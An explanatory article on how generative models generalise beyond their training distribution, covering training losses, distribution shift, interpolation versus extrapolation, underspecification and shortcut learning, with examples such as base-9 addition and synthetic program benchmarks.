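# Generalisation beyond the training distribution in generative models

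## How a generative model learns from examples

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, video or actions after training on a large collection of examples. People then use it for tasks that may or may not resemble those examples. Addition in different bases is a simple example. In base 10, 27 + 36 is 63. In base 9, which has no digit 9 and whose second column counts nines instead of tens, the sum is 64. The procedure is the same in both bases: add the units, carry if the total is too big for one digit, then add the next column. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, 1,000 two-digit additions in each base. It got every sum right in base 10 and 23.4 percent of them right in base 9.

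Nearly all the written addition in the world is in base 10, and the way a language model trains makes that matter.

### Probability and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the beginning of a text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

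$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

In the three-token text "Rain fell overnight", a model might give "Rain" a probability of 0.01 as the opening word, "fell" a probability of 0.2 after "Rain", and "overnight" 0.05 after "Rain fell". The whole text then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one in ten thousand.

Training tries to make the texts in the training data as probable as possible. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so developers work with logarithms and minimise the next-token loss, the average of minus log probability over all N tokens of the training data:

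$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(x_t \mid \text{the tokens before } x_t)$$

(The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the same objective with the opposite sign, as a sum of log probabilities that training maximises.) With natural logarithms, the three tokens of the example contribute 4.61, 1.61 and 3.00, and the loss is their average, 3.07. If training raises the probability of "overnight" from 0.05 to 0.10, the last term drops to 2.30 and the loss to 2.84. A token to which the model gave probability 1 would contribute 0.

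A neural network computes the probabilities through a long chain of simple arithmetic with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion of them. During training, a program computes the loss on a batch of text, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch. Nobody writes the rules of addition into the network, so any ability it has to add is a by-product of these adjustments.

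The loss is an average over the training distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different examples occur in the model's training data. If "fell" follows "Rain" in a fifth of cases, the loss is lowest when the model gives "fell" a probability of 0.2 after "Rain". Common patterns therefore influence the weights far more than rare ones, and text that never occurs has no influence. If one sum in ten thousand is in base 9, base 9 accounts for about a ten-thousandth of the influence that sums have on the weights.

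Many image and video generators are diffusion models, which train on a different task. A program adds random noise to each training picture, a little at a time, until nothing of the picture is left. In the version that *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) made popular, the network receives a noisy picture and the step number and has to predict the noise. The loss, as *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) explains, is the gap between the predicted noise and the real noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it step by step. The model again learns an approximation of the distribution its examples came from, according to the survey *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026).

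### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. It minimises the loss above over billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the resulting model a base model. A base model is good at continuing text. If given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the internet.

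Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller and usually narrower set of examples. A hospital could fine-tune a general model on radiological images, and a company that wants a chatbot could fine-tune one on questions paired with good answers. For language models, the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it counts only the tokens of the answer.

In reinforcement learning, the examples no longer have to contain answers. The model produces its own attempts, these are scored, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The scores can reflect which answers people prefer, or they can come from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a checking program to train the language model Mellum 2. It explains that every prompt in the data allowed an unambiguous check, so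 the developers did not need a separate scoring model, which would have had errors of its own. Base-9 addition would suit this method well, because a few lines of code can check any sum.

The stages differ greatly in size. For Olmo 3 7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for an intermediate stage, and 45 billion, less than 1 percent of the total, for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning combined. The intermediate stage, or midtraining, typically mixes general text with more specialised material such as code and mathematics, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025).

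Every stage of training contributes to the training distribution. If a developer runs reinforcement learning on base-9 sums, those sums are part of the model's training data, however rare they are on the web. "The internet" is therefore a poor description of a finished model's training data. Outsiders can seldom give a better one because, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers are inconsistent about disclosing what they train on.

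### What can still change once training is over

In-context learning means doing a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, the text the model receives, with the weights unchanged. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied it in GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. A user who wants French translations can write a few English words with their French equivalents, then end the prompt with an English word on its own, and the model continues the pattern. In a zero-shot test the prompt has only an instruction, while a few-shot test adds worked examples, typically between 10 and 100 for GPT-3. Fine-tuning for a single task usually took thousands of labelled examples or more. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in pretraining, and a good few-shot score is compatible with either.

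A chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that the model writes out before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight examples with such steps into the prompt of PaLM 540B, a Google model, and got what was then the best score on a standard set of mathematics word problems. Since late 2024 developers have also trained models to write long chains of thought without any prompting, and these go by the name of reasoning models. One response in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) deals with 66 + 50 in base 7. The chain converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts back to 146, which is correct. It never has to add in base 7 at all. It turns the unfamiliar sum into a familiar one and translates the result. (One correct sum is not an accuracy rate,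 of course, and researchers have not retired this kind of test: Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, ran eight reasoning models on addition and multiplication in base 7 and base 10.)

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act; Bengio and colleagues call it scaffolding. A coding assistant needs a harness to open files, run a program and read the error messages. A harness can change a model's score dramatically. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on puzzle games without instructions. On one game, the model scored 0.0 percent by itself and 97.1 percent inside a harness that researchers had handcrafted. On another, it scored 0.0 percent with and without the harness.

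The weights were the same in all four runs, so the score reflects the model and the harness together. It also matters who supplied the strategy. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes situations that are new to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developer, and only the stricter standard excludes solutions that a person worked out beforehand. The boundary between model and harness can also shift. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, chain of thought began as a harness around GPT-3 before developers started training it into models.

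### What an ordinary test set measures

The usual way to check a trained model is to set some examples aside before training and test the model on them afterwards. This detects pure memorisation, because a model that had only stored the answers to its training questions would do badly on new ones.

The test set does not reveal much else. The training and test examples come from the same distribution, so the average score on the test set estimates the average score over that distribution, and rare cases hardly affect an average. Suppose again that one sum in ten thousand is in base 9, and that a model gets all of those wrong and every other sum right. Its expected score is 99.99 percent. About nine in ten test sets of 1,000 sums will contain none in base 9, and the model will score 100 percent on them.

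Testing a model on new samples from its training distribution measures in-distribution performance. Chollet calls the ability to handle new points from a known distribution local generalisation, and he applies the term more strictly than many researchers would. CoinRun is a video game for testing artificial players on levels they have not seen before. Chollet considers this a test of local generalisation only, because the unseen levels come from the same distribution as the training levels.

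When a model is trained on data on the scale of the web, the test questions may be in its training data. This problem is known as data contamination, and Bengio and colleagues report that most developers do not currently track or disclose it. Keeping the questions secret only partly helps. The ARC Prize Foundation's earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of coloured grid puzzles, and the foundation uses unpublished puzzles for official scoring. When it ran Google's Gemini 3 on them, it gave the model the grids as plain integers, without stating which colour each integer stood for. The model still named the right colours in its chain of thought. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the published puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. If so, the model had already trained on puzzles of the same kind, even though each secret puzzle was new to it. The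 same test can therefore be well outside one model's training distribution but inside the next model's.

### Generalising and adapting

The phrase "handling new tasks" covers two different abilities, and a model can have one without the other. A model generalises when it gets a new case right immediately, given only the statement of the task. It adapts when it starts out wrong or unreliable and learns to get the task right through examples, feedback or further training.

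Wu and colleagues measured both generalisation and adaptation with their base-9 sums. With no worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 got 23.4 percent right, or 38.6 percent when told to think step by step. Both figures measure generalisation. Accuracy rose to 48.1 percent with one worked base-9 example in the prompt, 79.7 percent with four, and 88.4 percent with sixteen. This rise is adaptation, because a model adapts when it receives new information about the task from outside, whether or not its weights change. A chain of thought adds no such information, however long it is, so a correct answer reached through one is still generalisation.

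Chollet uses "generalisation" more broadly, for any ability to handle situations unlike those already encountered, and emphasises how efficiently a system acquires a skill. He argues that with unlimited training data an experimenter can produce almost any level of skill, so one can learn little about the system from its skill level alone. A model that adds well in base 9 after four examples has done something different from a model that needed a million, even if their final scores are equal. A measurement of adaptation therefore needs to include how much help the model had as well as its score. GPT-4 adapted to base 9 quickly at first and then slowed down. Four examples more than doubled its accuracy, but going from eight to sixteen added less than three percentage points, and it still got about one sum in nine wrong.

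## What counts as beyond the training distribution

Suppose a model has trained on sums in base 10 and base 9, and two tests mix the bases differently.

| Kind of sum | Share of training data | Share of test A | Share of test B | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 10 | 90% | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| Base 9 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 60% |
| Base 8 | 0% | 0% | 50% | unknown |

The model would score 95.1 percent on new sums mixed in the same proportions as the training data. It would score 79.5 percent on test A, although every kind of sum in test A also occurs in the training data. Test A is a density shift, a change in how often each kind of example occurs. Test B is a support shift because it includes base-8 sums, which never occur in the training data. These sums are outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of examples to which it gives a probability above zero.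 The model could score anywhere from 49.5 to 99.5 percent on test B.

Both tests are out-of-distribution (OOD), which only means that they come from a different distribution than the training data. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) treats the two kinds of change as two levels of the same problem, and the second level is much harder to reason about. Under a density shift, one can put a ceiling on the damage:

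$$\text{test error} \le \left(\max_x \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\right) \times \text{training-distribution error}$$

In test A, base-9 sums are five times as common as in training, and nothing else has become more common, so the error rate can rise at most fivefold, from 4.9 to 24.5 percent. It actually rises to 20.5 percent. For base-8 sums, the ratio of test frequency to training frequency is 0.5 divided by zero, so this argument gives no upper bound. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves a more refined guarantee of this kind but acknowledges that it excludes most of the cases people care about, in which the test may include points that never occurred in training.

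An example can be missing from the training data and still be inside the support. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. If the training data contain a random 6,000 of them, the other 2,100 are new to the model, but they could just as easily have been among the 6,000. Nobody knows the process that produced the text on the web, so we can't tell whether an example missing from it had a probability of zero or of one in a trillion. In practice, "outside the support" usually means that the training data contain nothing sufficiently similar, and people have to decide what counts as similar.

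### New inputs and new tasks

A shift can affect the inputs or the rule that links inputs to correct outputs. With x for the input and y for the output, any distribution over examples splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

If a model trains on two-digit sums and is tested on four-digit sums, the input distribution p(x) changes but the rule stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If the test has the same two-digit sums in base 9, the inputs stay the same but the answers change, which is called concept shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review.

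Here, a task is a rule. A four-digit sum is a new input for an old task, while base-9 addition is a new task even if every digit is familiar. The input "27 + 36" doesn't specify the base, so it would be unfair to count the answer 63 as a failure to generalise. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* observes that researchers commonly handle such conflicts by turning the change of task into a change of input. Stating the base in the prompt does this. For a prompted language model, a new task therefore arrives as a new input with an unusual instruction, but most new inputs do not contain a new task.

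The split between covariate shift and concept shift works less well for inputs that the training distribution doesn't cover. A model trained only on two-digit sums has no data on how to add four-digit numbers, so treating the longer sums as the same task is a human judgement. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows formally that the training distribution's rule for outputs is arbitrary where it has no inputs, so how much the rule has changed there is not well defined.

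### Interpolation and extrapolation

Another common way to describe novelty is geometric. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls it a folk theory that neural networks are good at interpolation (filling in between known examples) and poor at extrapolation (going beyond them). To make this precise, one can write each example as a list of d numbers, which is a point in d-dimensional space. The convex hull of the training points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For points on a line, it is the stretch from the lowest to the highest, and for points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A prediction is interpolation if the new point lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

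Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this definition puts almost everything outside. They start from a theorem about points scattered evenly in a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of training points N exceeds

$$N = \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

The theorem concerns the limit of large d, but it gives a rough threshold of 51 points in 20 dimensions, 670,000 in 50 and 11 trillion in 100. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions.

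Real data behaved in the same way. Balestriero and colleagues passed images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs, through a trained recognition network that describes each image with 512 numbers. They kept a random selection of these numbers and checked how many test images fell inside the hull of about a million training images. The share was 90 percent with 10 numbers, 26 percent with 20 and 1 percent with 30. Test and training images came from the same collection, so this was ordinary in-distribution testing. Since networks do well on such tests, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor indicator of failure, and they call for better geometric definitions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolation even without any distribution shift, because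 most of the volume lies near the boundary.

Whether a prediction counts as interpolation or extrapolation can depend on the coordinates used. Suppose the training points are spaced every 10 degrees around a circle, and a new point lies on the circle at 15 degrees. In x and y coordinates, the new point is outside the convex hull of the training points by 0.4 percent of the radius, so the prediction is extrapolation. If each point is described by its angle instead, 15 lies between 10 and 20, and the same prediction is interpolation.

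*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) tests whether real networks represent images in a way that places new ones inside the convex hull of the training set. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs, took the 128 numbers that each computes just before its answer, and used a second network to compress them. Compressing them to eight numbers, or even four, preserved the classifier's accuracy and put nearly all test images inside the hull. With 16 numbers about half were inside, so he could compare images on either side of the boundary. Distance to the nearest training image predicted errors better than the boundary did. The classifier was usually right about images just outside the hull, but not about images inside it that were far from any training image.

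Compression can also make extrapolation look like interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues applied common compression methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the convex hull of the others, but the resulting two-dimensional pictures showed corners surrounded by other corners. Bonnasse-Gahot's result is more reliable than these pictures because his classifiers still worked when given the compressed data. However, he tested small image classifiers, not generative models. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* describes both accounts as probably right, in that most predictions are extrapolation in the original coordinates but close to interpolation in a suitable smaller set.

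Whether something is "far from the data" depends on how the data is represented. A text in capitals shares almost no characters with the same text in lower case, but the two become identical if everything is first converted to lower case. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) similarly argues that comparing densities in the original data space can be too pessimistic, since two sets that don't overlap there may still be related in some deeper way.

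Training data may also not vary at all along the dimension that matters. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) calls predictions that move along such a dimension hyperpolation. With the base as a coordinate, a model trained on sums in bases 8 and 10 must interpolate to handle base 9 and extrapolate to handle base 12. If it has trained only on base 10, every other base is hyperpolation, because the data contain no example of what changing the base does.

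### Two distances between programs

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, built a small test domain in which they could measure every distance. Its programs take one number x and return another, using up to six operators chosen from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. The researchers generated all such programs, about 7 million after removing duplicates and unusable ones. They then trained small language models to write a program from 1,000 input-output pairs. An answer counted as correct if it reproduced all the pairs. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt.

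Syntactic distance between programs compares the structure of their code, and semantic distance compares the shapes of the curves they compute. The programs x × (x + x) and x × x + x × x have different structures but compute the same curve, so their semantic distance is zero. Replacing the multiplication sign in x × x with a plus sign gives x + x, which changes the curve from a parabola to a straight line.

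The first experiment tested density shift. Each model trained on a million programs from one of three samples. The Syntactic sample was spread evenly over code structures and the Semantic sample over curve shapes. For the Diverse sample, the researchers drew evenly from groups of programs that compute the same function, to vary both code structure and curve shape. The table gives pass@1 on each kind of test.

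| Training sample | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Semantic | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

Voigt and colleagues summarise this as diverse sampling raising scores outside the training distribution from about 10 to about 19 percent. The fairest comparison is on the Syntactic test, which was a shifted test for both the Semantic model (10.6 percent) and the Diverse model (19.5 percent). The Syntactic model scored above 10 percent on both of its shifted tests, so the gain over that model is smaller. But on the Semantic test, the specialised model beat the Diverse one by more than 11 percentage points.

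For support shift, the researchers set a radius around the centre of each space that enclosed 80 percent of the programs. They trained models on programs inside the radius and tested them on unseen programs from inside and outside. In the semantic space, pass@1 was 13.1 percent on both sides. In the syntactic space, it fell by 5.8 percentage points, from 18.8 percent inside to 13.0 percent outside. The "over 30%" in the paper's abstract is this drop in relative terms. The gap remained when the models had ten attempts (41.6 against 30.5 percent), and larger models did not close it.

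The models could thus produce curves of unfamiliar shapes from familiar kinds of code, but had more trouble when the code itself needed an unfamiliar structure. Some of that trouble may arise because the outer programs are harder for any model, and Voigt and colleagues report no comparison model trained on those programs to test this. When they repeated the experiment with only the shortest program for each function, the relative drop grew to about 56 percent, but this was a fall in pass@1 from only 0.4 percent to 0.2 percent. The models also had at most eight layers and wrote no chain of thought, so the figures are a poor guide to what the large reasoning models of 2026 can do.

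On the shifted tests, the problems the models solved were on average closer to a training example than the ones they failed. This agrees with what Bonnasse-Gahot found for images, and suggests that asking how far a test is from the training data, and by which measure, is more useful than asking whether it is inside or outside the training distribution.

### New to the system and new to its developers

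Chollet sorts generalisation into degrees according to how much of the novelty someone could have prepared for. The lowest is no generalisation, as in a program that plays noughts and crosses by going through every possible position. The next is local generalisation, which an ordinary test set measures. Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. A robot that could walk into any unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee would have it. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems arguably lacked broad generalisation, and that only humans and possibly other intelligent species showed the extreme kind.

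These degrees have no numerical boundaries, and they depend on whose experience counts. Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalisation, which counts only the system's own experience, from the stricter developer-aware generalisation, which also counts its developers' experience. In the 1960s, Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that could solve geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. A puzzle might be new to the program, but Evans knew that kind of puzzle and had worked out how to solve it. Intelligence tests rely on people not practising for them, and Chollet argues that this condition is hard to enforce for machines. He therefore wants test tasks that neither the system nor its developers have met before.

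The developers of a language model rarely hand-code solutions to test tasks, but they do choose its training data. If they add examples that resemble a test they expect the model to face, the test measures only local generalisation.

### Three borderline cases

The sentence "The dentist returned the accordion before the eclipse" may never have appeared in print. Exact novelty is easy to produce, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, and a training set of several trillion tokens can contain only a tiny fraction of them. But the words, the grammar and the task of continuing an English sentence are all ordinary, so a model that handles the sentence well has shown local generalisation.

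A known algorithm in an invented programming language is harder to classify. Countless textbooks explain, for example, how to search a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. But the text of the program is unlike anything in the training data, and the rule that links this text to what a computer does is new. How new it is depends on the language. If the language is Python with renamed commands, the model only needs to learn the new names. If it has no loops or variables, the model may have to rebuild the familiar solution from other parts. Researchers have turned such languages into benchmarks, but a score is hard to interpret without a description of the language.

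The statement of an unsolved mathematical problem may well be in a model's training data, perhaps many times, while the solution is not. The model's developers do not know the solution either, so the problem meets Chollet's stricter standard better than almost any benchmark could. But if the proof combines known techniques, each step may resemble thousands of published ones, and only the combination is new. The problem may have remained open because few people knew all the techniques or had the patience to combine them. A newly invented game that a child can learn in five minutes could be further from the training data than such a proof.

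### Testing when the training data are secret

Placing a test on any of these scales requires knowing what the model was trained on. Psychologists ask children for the plural of an invented noun such as "wug" to test whether they have learned a rule rather than a list of words. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* points out that the same test is hard to interpret for a large language model, because without access to its training data nobody can be sure that the invented words are new to it. Contamination affects programming tests too. Voigt and colleagues cite 2024 work that found severe overlap between training data and two widely used sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP.

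Researchers who make the training corpus themselves, as Voigt and colleagues did, know every example in it and can measure how far each test item is from the nearest one. But they can usually afford to train only small models on simple material, and the weaknesses of those models may not appear in one trained on trillions of tokens.

Another remedy is to write the test after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its data end. LiveCodeBench does this with programming problems. If the cutoff is known, the model cannot have trained on the problems as published. A new problem can still closely resemble many old ones, and Voigt and colleagues note that nobody can measure how closely without the pretraining data. The method also doesn't protect the test from later models trained on more recent data.

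Testers can also invent a rule, explain it in the prompt and ask the model to apply it. This works with the largest models, and a program can generate new rules for every test, so answers to earlier tests don't help. But testers tend to build rules from familiar parts, and once a family of rules is public, developers can train on it. An invented rule is good evidence that the exact task is new, but researchers can measure how new it is only if they control the training corpus.

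Some researchers instead look for signs of unfamiliar input in the model's internal activity. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent this activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple stories that should contain no misspellings, so that a typo would be outside the support. When every word had a typo, the number of active features in one layer rose by nearly 30 percent. Their "energy score" combines the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the model's activity with how strongly rare features respond. A feature active on 1 percent of the autoencoder's training examples gets a weight of about 4.6, while one active on half of them gets a weight of zero.

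They also put typos into a standard multiple-choice exam. With typos in 5 percent of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent, and the number of active features rose. The accuracy of the more recent GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3 to 86.5 percent. Misspellings are common on the web, so for these models the change is probably a density shift rather than a support shift. The autoencoder for Llama was trained on a collection of chatbot conversations, so a high energy score means that Llama's internal activity is unusual compared with those conversations. The input may still be common in Llama's own training data.

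## Why training data leave behaviour elsewhere undetermined

Even an exact measure of how far an input lies from the training data would not settle what a model does with it. The training data leave that open, and the argument for this has four premises:

1. Training minimises an average loss over the training examples, so no other example contributes to it.
2. Many rules agree on the training examples and differ elsewhere.
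3. Which of these rules a model ends up with depends on the learning method's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes the method prefer one rule over others that fit the data equally well.
4. Nothing in the training data guarantees that this bias suits a new task.

The conclusion is that a low loss, by itself, guarantees nothing about inputs outside the support of the training distribution.

Suppose a model that predicts the next letter is trained on a corpus that never contains the letter "c". The loss counts only predictions made after text from the corpus, so it includes none made after a "c". Two models that agree everywhere else therefore have the same loss, even if one always predicts "h" after "c" and the other always predicts "z". Adding more text without a "c" would not distinguish them. The corpus does train the model not to produce a "c", because any probability it gives to "c"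 leaves less for the letters that do occur. But it doesn't determine what the model predicts after a user types one.

### What the loss leaves out

Real inputs are seldom as unlike the training data as that "c". Most unfamiliar prompts consist of tokens that appeared in training, and the same weights process every prompt, so training on one text also changes the model's output on others, including unseen prompts, where the loss does not score the output.

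Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, measured this effect in a tiny artificial language with two rules. Every text has as many a's as b's, and an a never follows a b, as in "aaabbb". The prompt "abaa" breaks the rule about order, so it has probability zero in training, but a model can still make the numbers match by adding "bb". The researchers trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and gave it prompts that broke the rule about order. It made the numbers match in 43.7 percent of cases, on average over 20 training runs, while an untrained network never did.

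Reizinger and colleagues also trained two other models, one with additional helpful examples and one with additional poisoned examples. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, yet their success rates on the rule-breaking prompts differed widely. The low test loss therefore can't explain the 43.7 percent, which they attribute to inductive bias.

Rare kinds of prompt, such as the rare base-9 sums, can have too little influence on the loss to matter, even if no text on the web has a probability of exactly zero. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for in-context learning. They start from an artificial text distribution for which in-context learning provably works, then construct a second distribution, arbitrarily close to the first, that gives wrong answers once the prompt is long enough.

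Developers sometimes add loss terms that are not averages over examples, such as a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty can affect outputs on unseen inputs, but it contains no information about the correct outputs for those inputs, so it is best counted as part of the inductive bias.

### Many rules that fit equally well

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give an example without a neural network. A standard epidemic model has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D for which people stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both versions fit the early data, but the ten-day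 infection peaks with about 30 percent of the population infected at once, and the two-day infection with about 4.5 percent.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. This becomes a problem when the models behave differently in use. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

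A larger classifier, first trained on another big collection of images, did much better, scoring 86.2 percent on ordinary images and 55.5 percent on pixelated ones. Copies of it that differed only in fine-tuning still varied more on the pixelated images than on the ordinary ones. But chance explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy. The ResNets lost 56 percentage points on average to pixelation, far more than the differences between them, so most of the drop must come from something they had in common.

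In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model, 100 times with different random seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 percent on ordinary test pairs, but from 0.0 to 66.2 percent on pairs with swapped roles, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful models used syntax, while the others used something close to an unordered list of the words.

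Later results on models that generate text are more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five model sizes, and found that training was highly consistent, with some outliers. The largest model had only 410 million weights. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models trained with different seeds come to agree on frequent tokens faster and more reliably than on infrequent ones. We would expect this if training data leave more of a model's behaviour to chance where they are scarce.

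### How a learning method chooses one rule

If several rules fit the training data equally well, the model's inductive bias determines which one it learns. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) lists the network's architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation procedure as the components of inductive bias.

The effect of architecture is easiest to see in networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so its graph is two straight lines joined at a kink. A network that combines many ReLUs can follow a curve closely by placing kinks along it, but beyond the last kink it can only continue in a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that a trained network's predictions become nearly linear soon after its inputs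 leave the training data. They proved this for an idealised two-layer network with infinite width and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in predictions outside the training range.

Suppose an idealised network is trained to square numbers using examples between 0 and 2, fits them perfectly, and continues along the tangent beyond 2. The curve has a height of 4 and a slope of 4 at x = 2, so for larger x the network computes 4 + 4(x − 2).

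| x | Correct answer, x² | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 25 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 36 |

Beyond 2, the error is (x − 2)², which grows without limit. More examples between 0 and 2 would not reduce this error, because the network already fits that range perfectly.

The preference for straight lines is correct when the target function is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that the idealised network learns a linear function correctly everywhere, given enough training data that cover every direction from the origin. When the training data left out some directions, for example because one input never varied, errors outside the training range were much larger. In networks whose units square their input, two-layer versions extrapolated quadratic functions well but four-layer versions did not, because extra layers produce higher powers of the input.

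The result does not predict how a chatbot would continue a list of square numbers. Language models combine layers of this kind with other operations, and they receive numbers as tokens, not as points on a line. Their training data also contain many square numbers.

### Shortcuts

An unsuitable bias can lead to a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) could each be used to tell them apart. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the object, so it had learned to go by position.

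People would classify the pictures by shape, but the training pictures contain no evidence that shape is the right criterion. The network's architecture made it possible to classify by position instead. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same weights at every position.

They also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospitals, for example by a metal token visible on the scan. Since some hospitals had more pneumonia cases than others, knowing the hospital was enough to predict pneumonia reasonably well.

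For the stars and moons, the intended rule would have fitted the training data as well as the shortcut did. D'Amour and colleagues point out that in other cases the intended rule would fit worse. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks, which doctors had made around lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, so a network that ignored the ink would have had a higher loss. The rule that uses the ink therefore fits the training data better, but it is the wrong rule for a clinic where no doctor has examined the patient yet.

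### No free lunch and the reply to it

No learning method has a bias that suits every task. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) showed that all learning methods have the same average accuracy on unseen examples if every possible rule is equally likely. This result is now known as a no-free-lunch theorem.

Suppose there are ten possible inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and the training data contain seven of them. Eight rules fit these seven answers, one for each way of filling in the other three. Whatever a model predicts for those three, each prediction is right under four of the eight rules and wrong under the other four. Averaged over the eight rules, every learning method therefore gets 50 percent of the three right. Even cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that did best on examples held out from the training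 data, is no better on this average than choosing the method that did worst.

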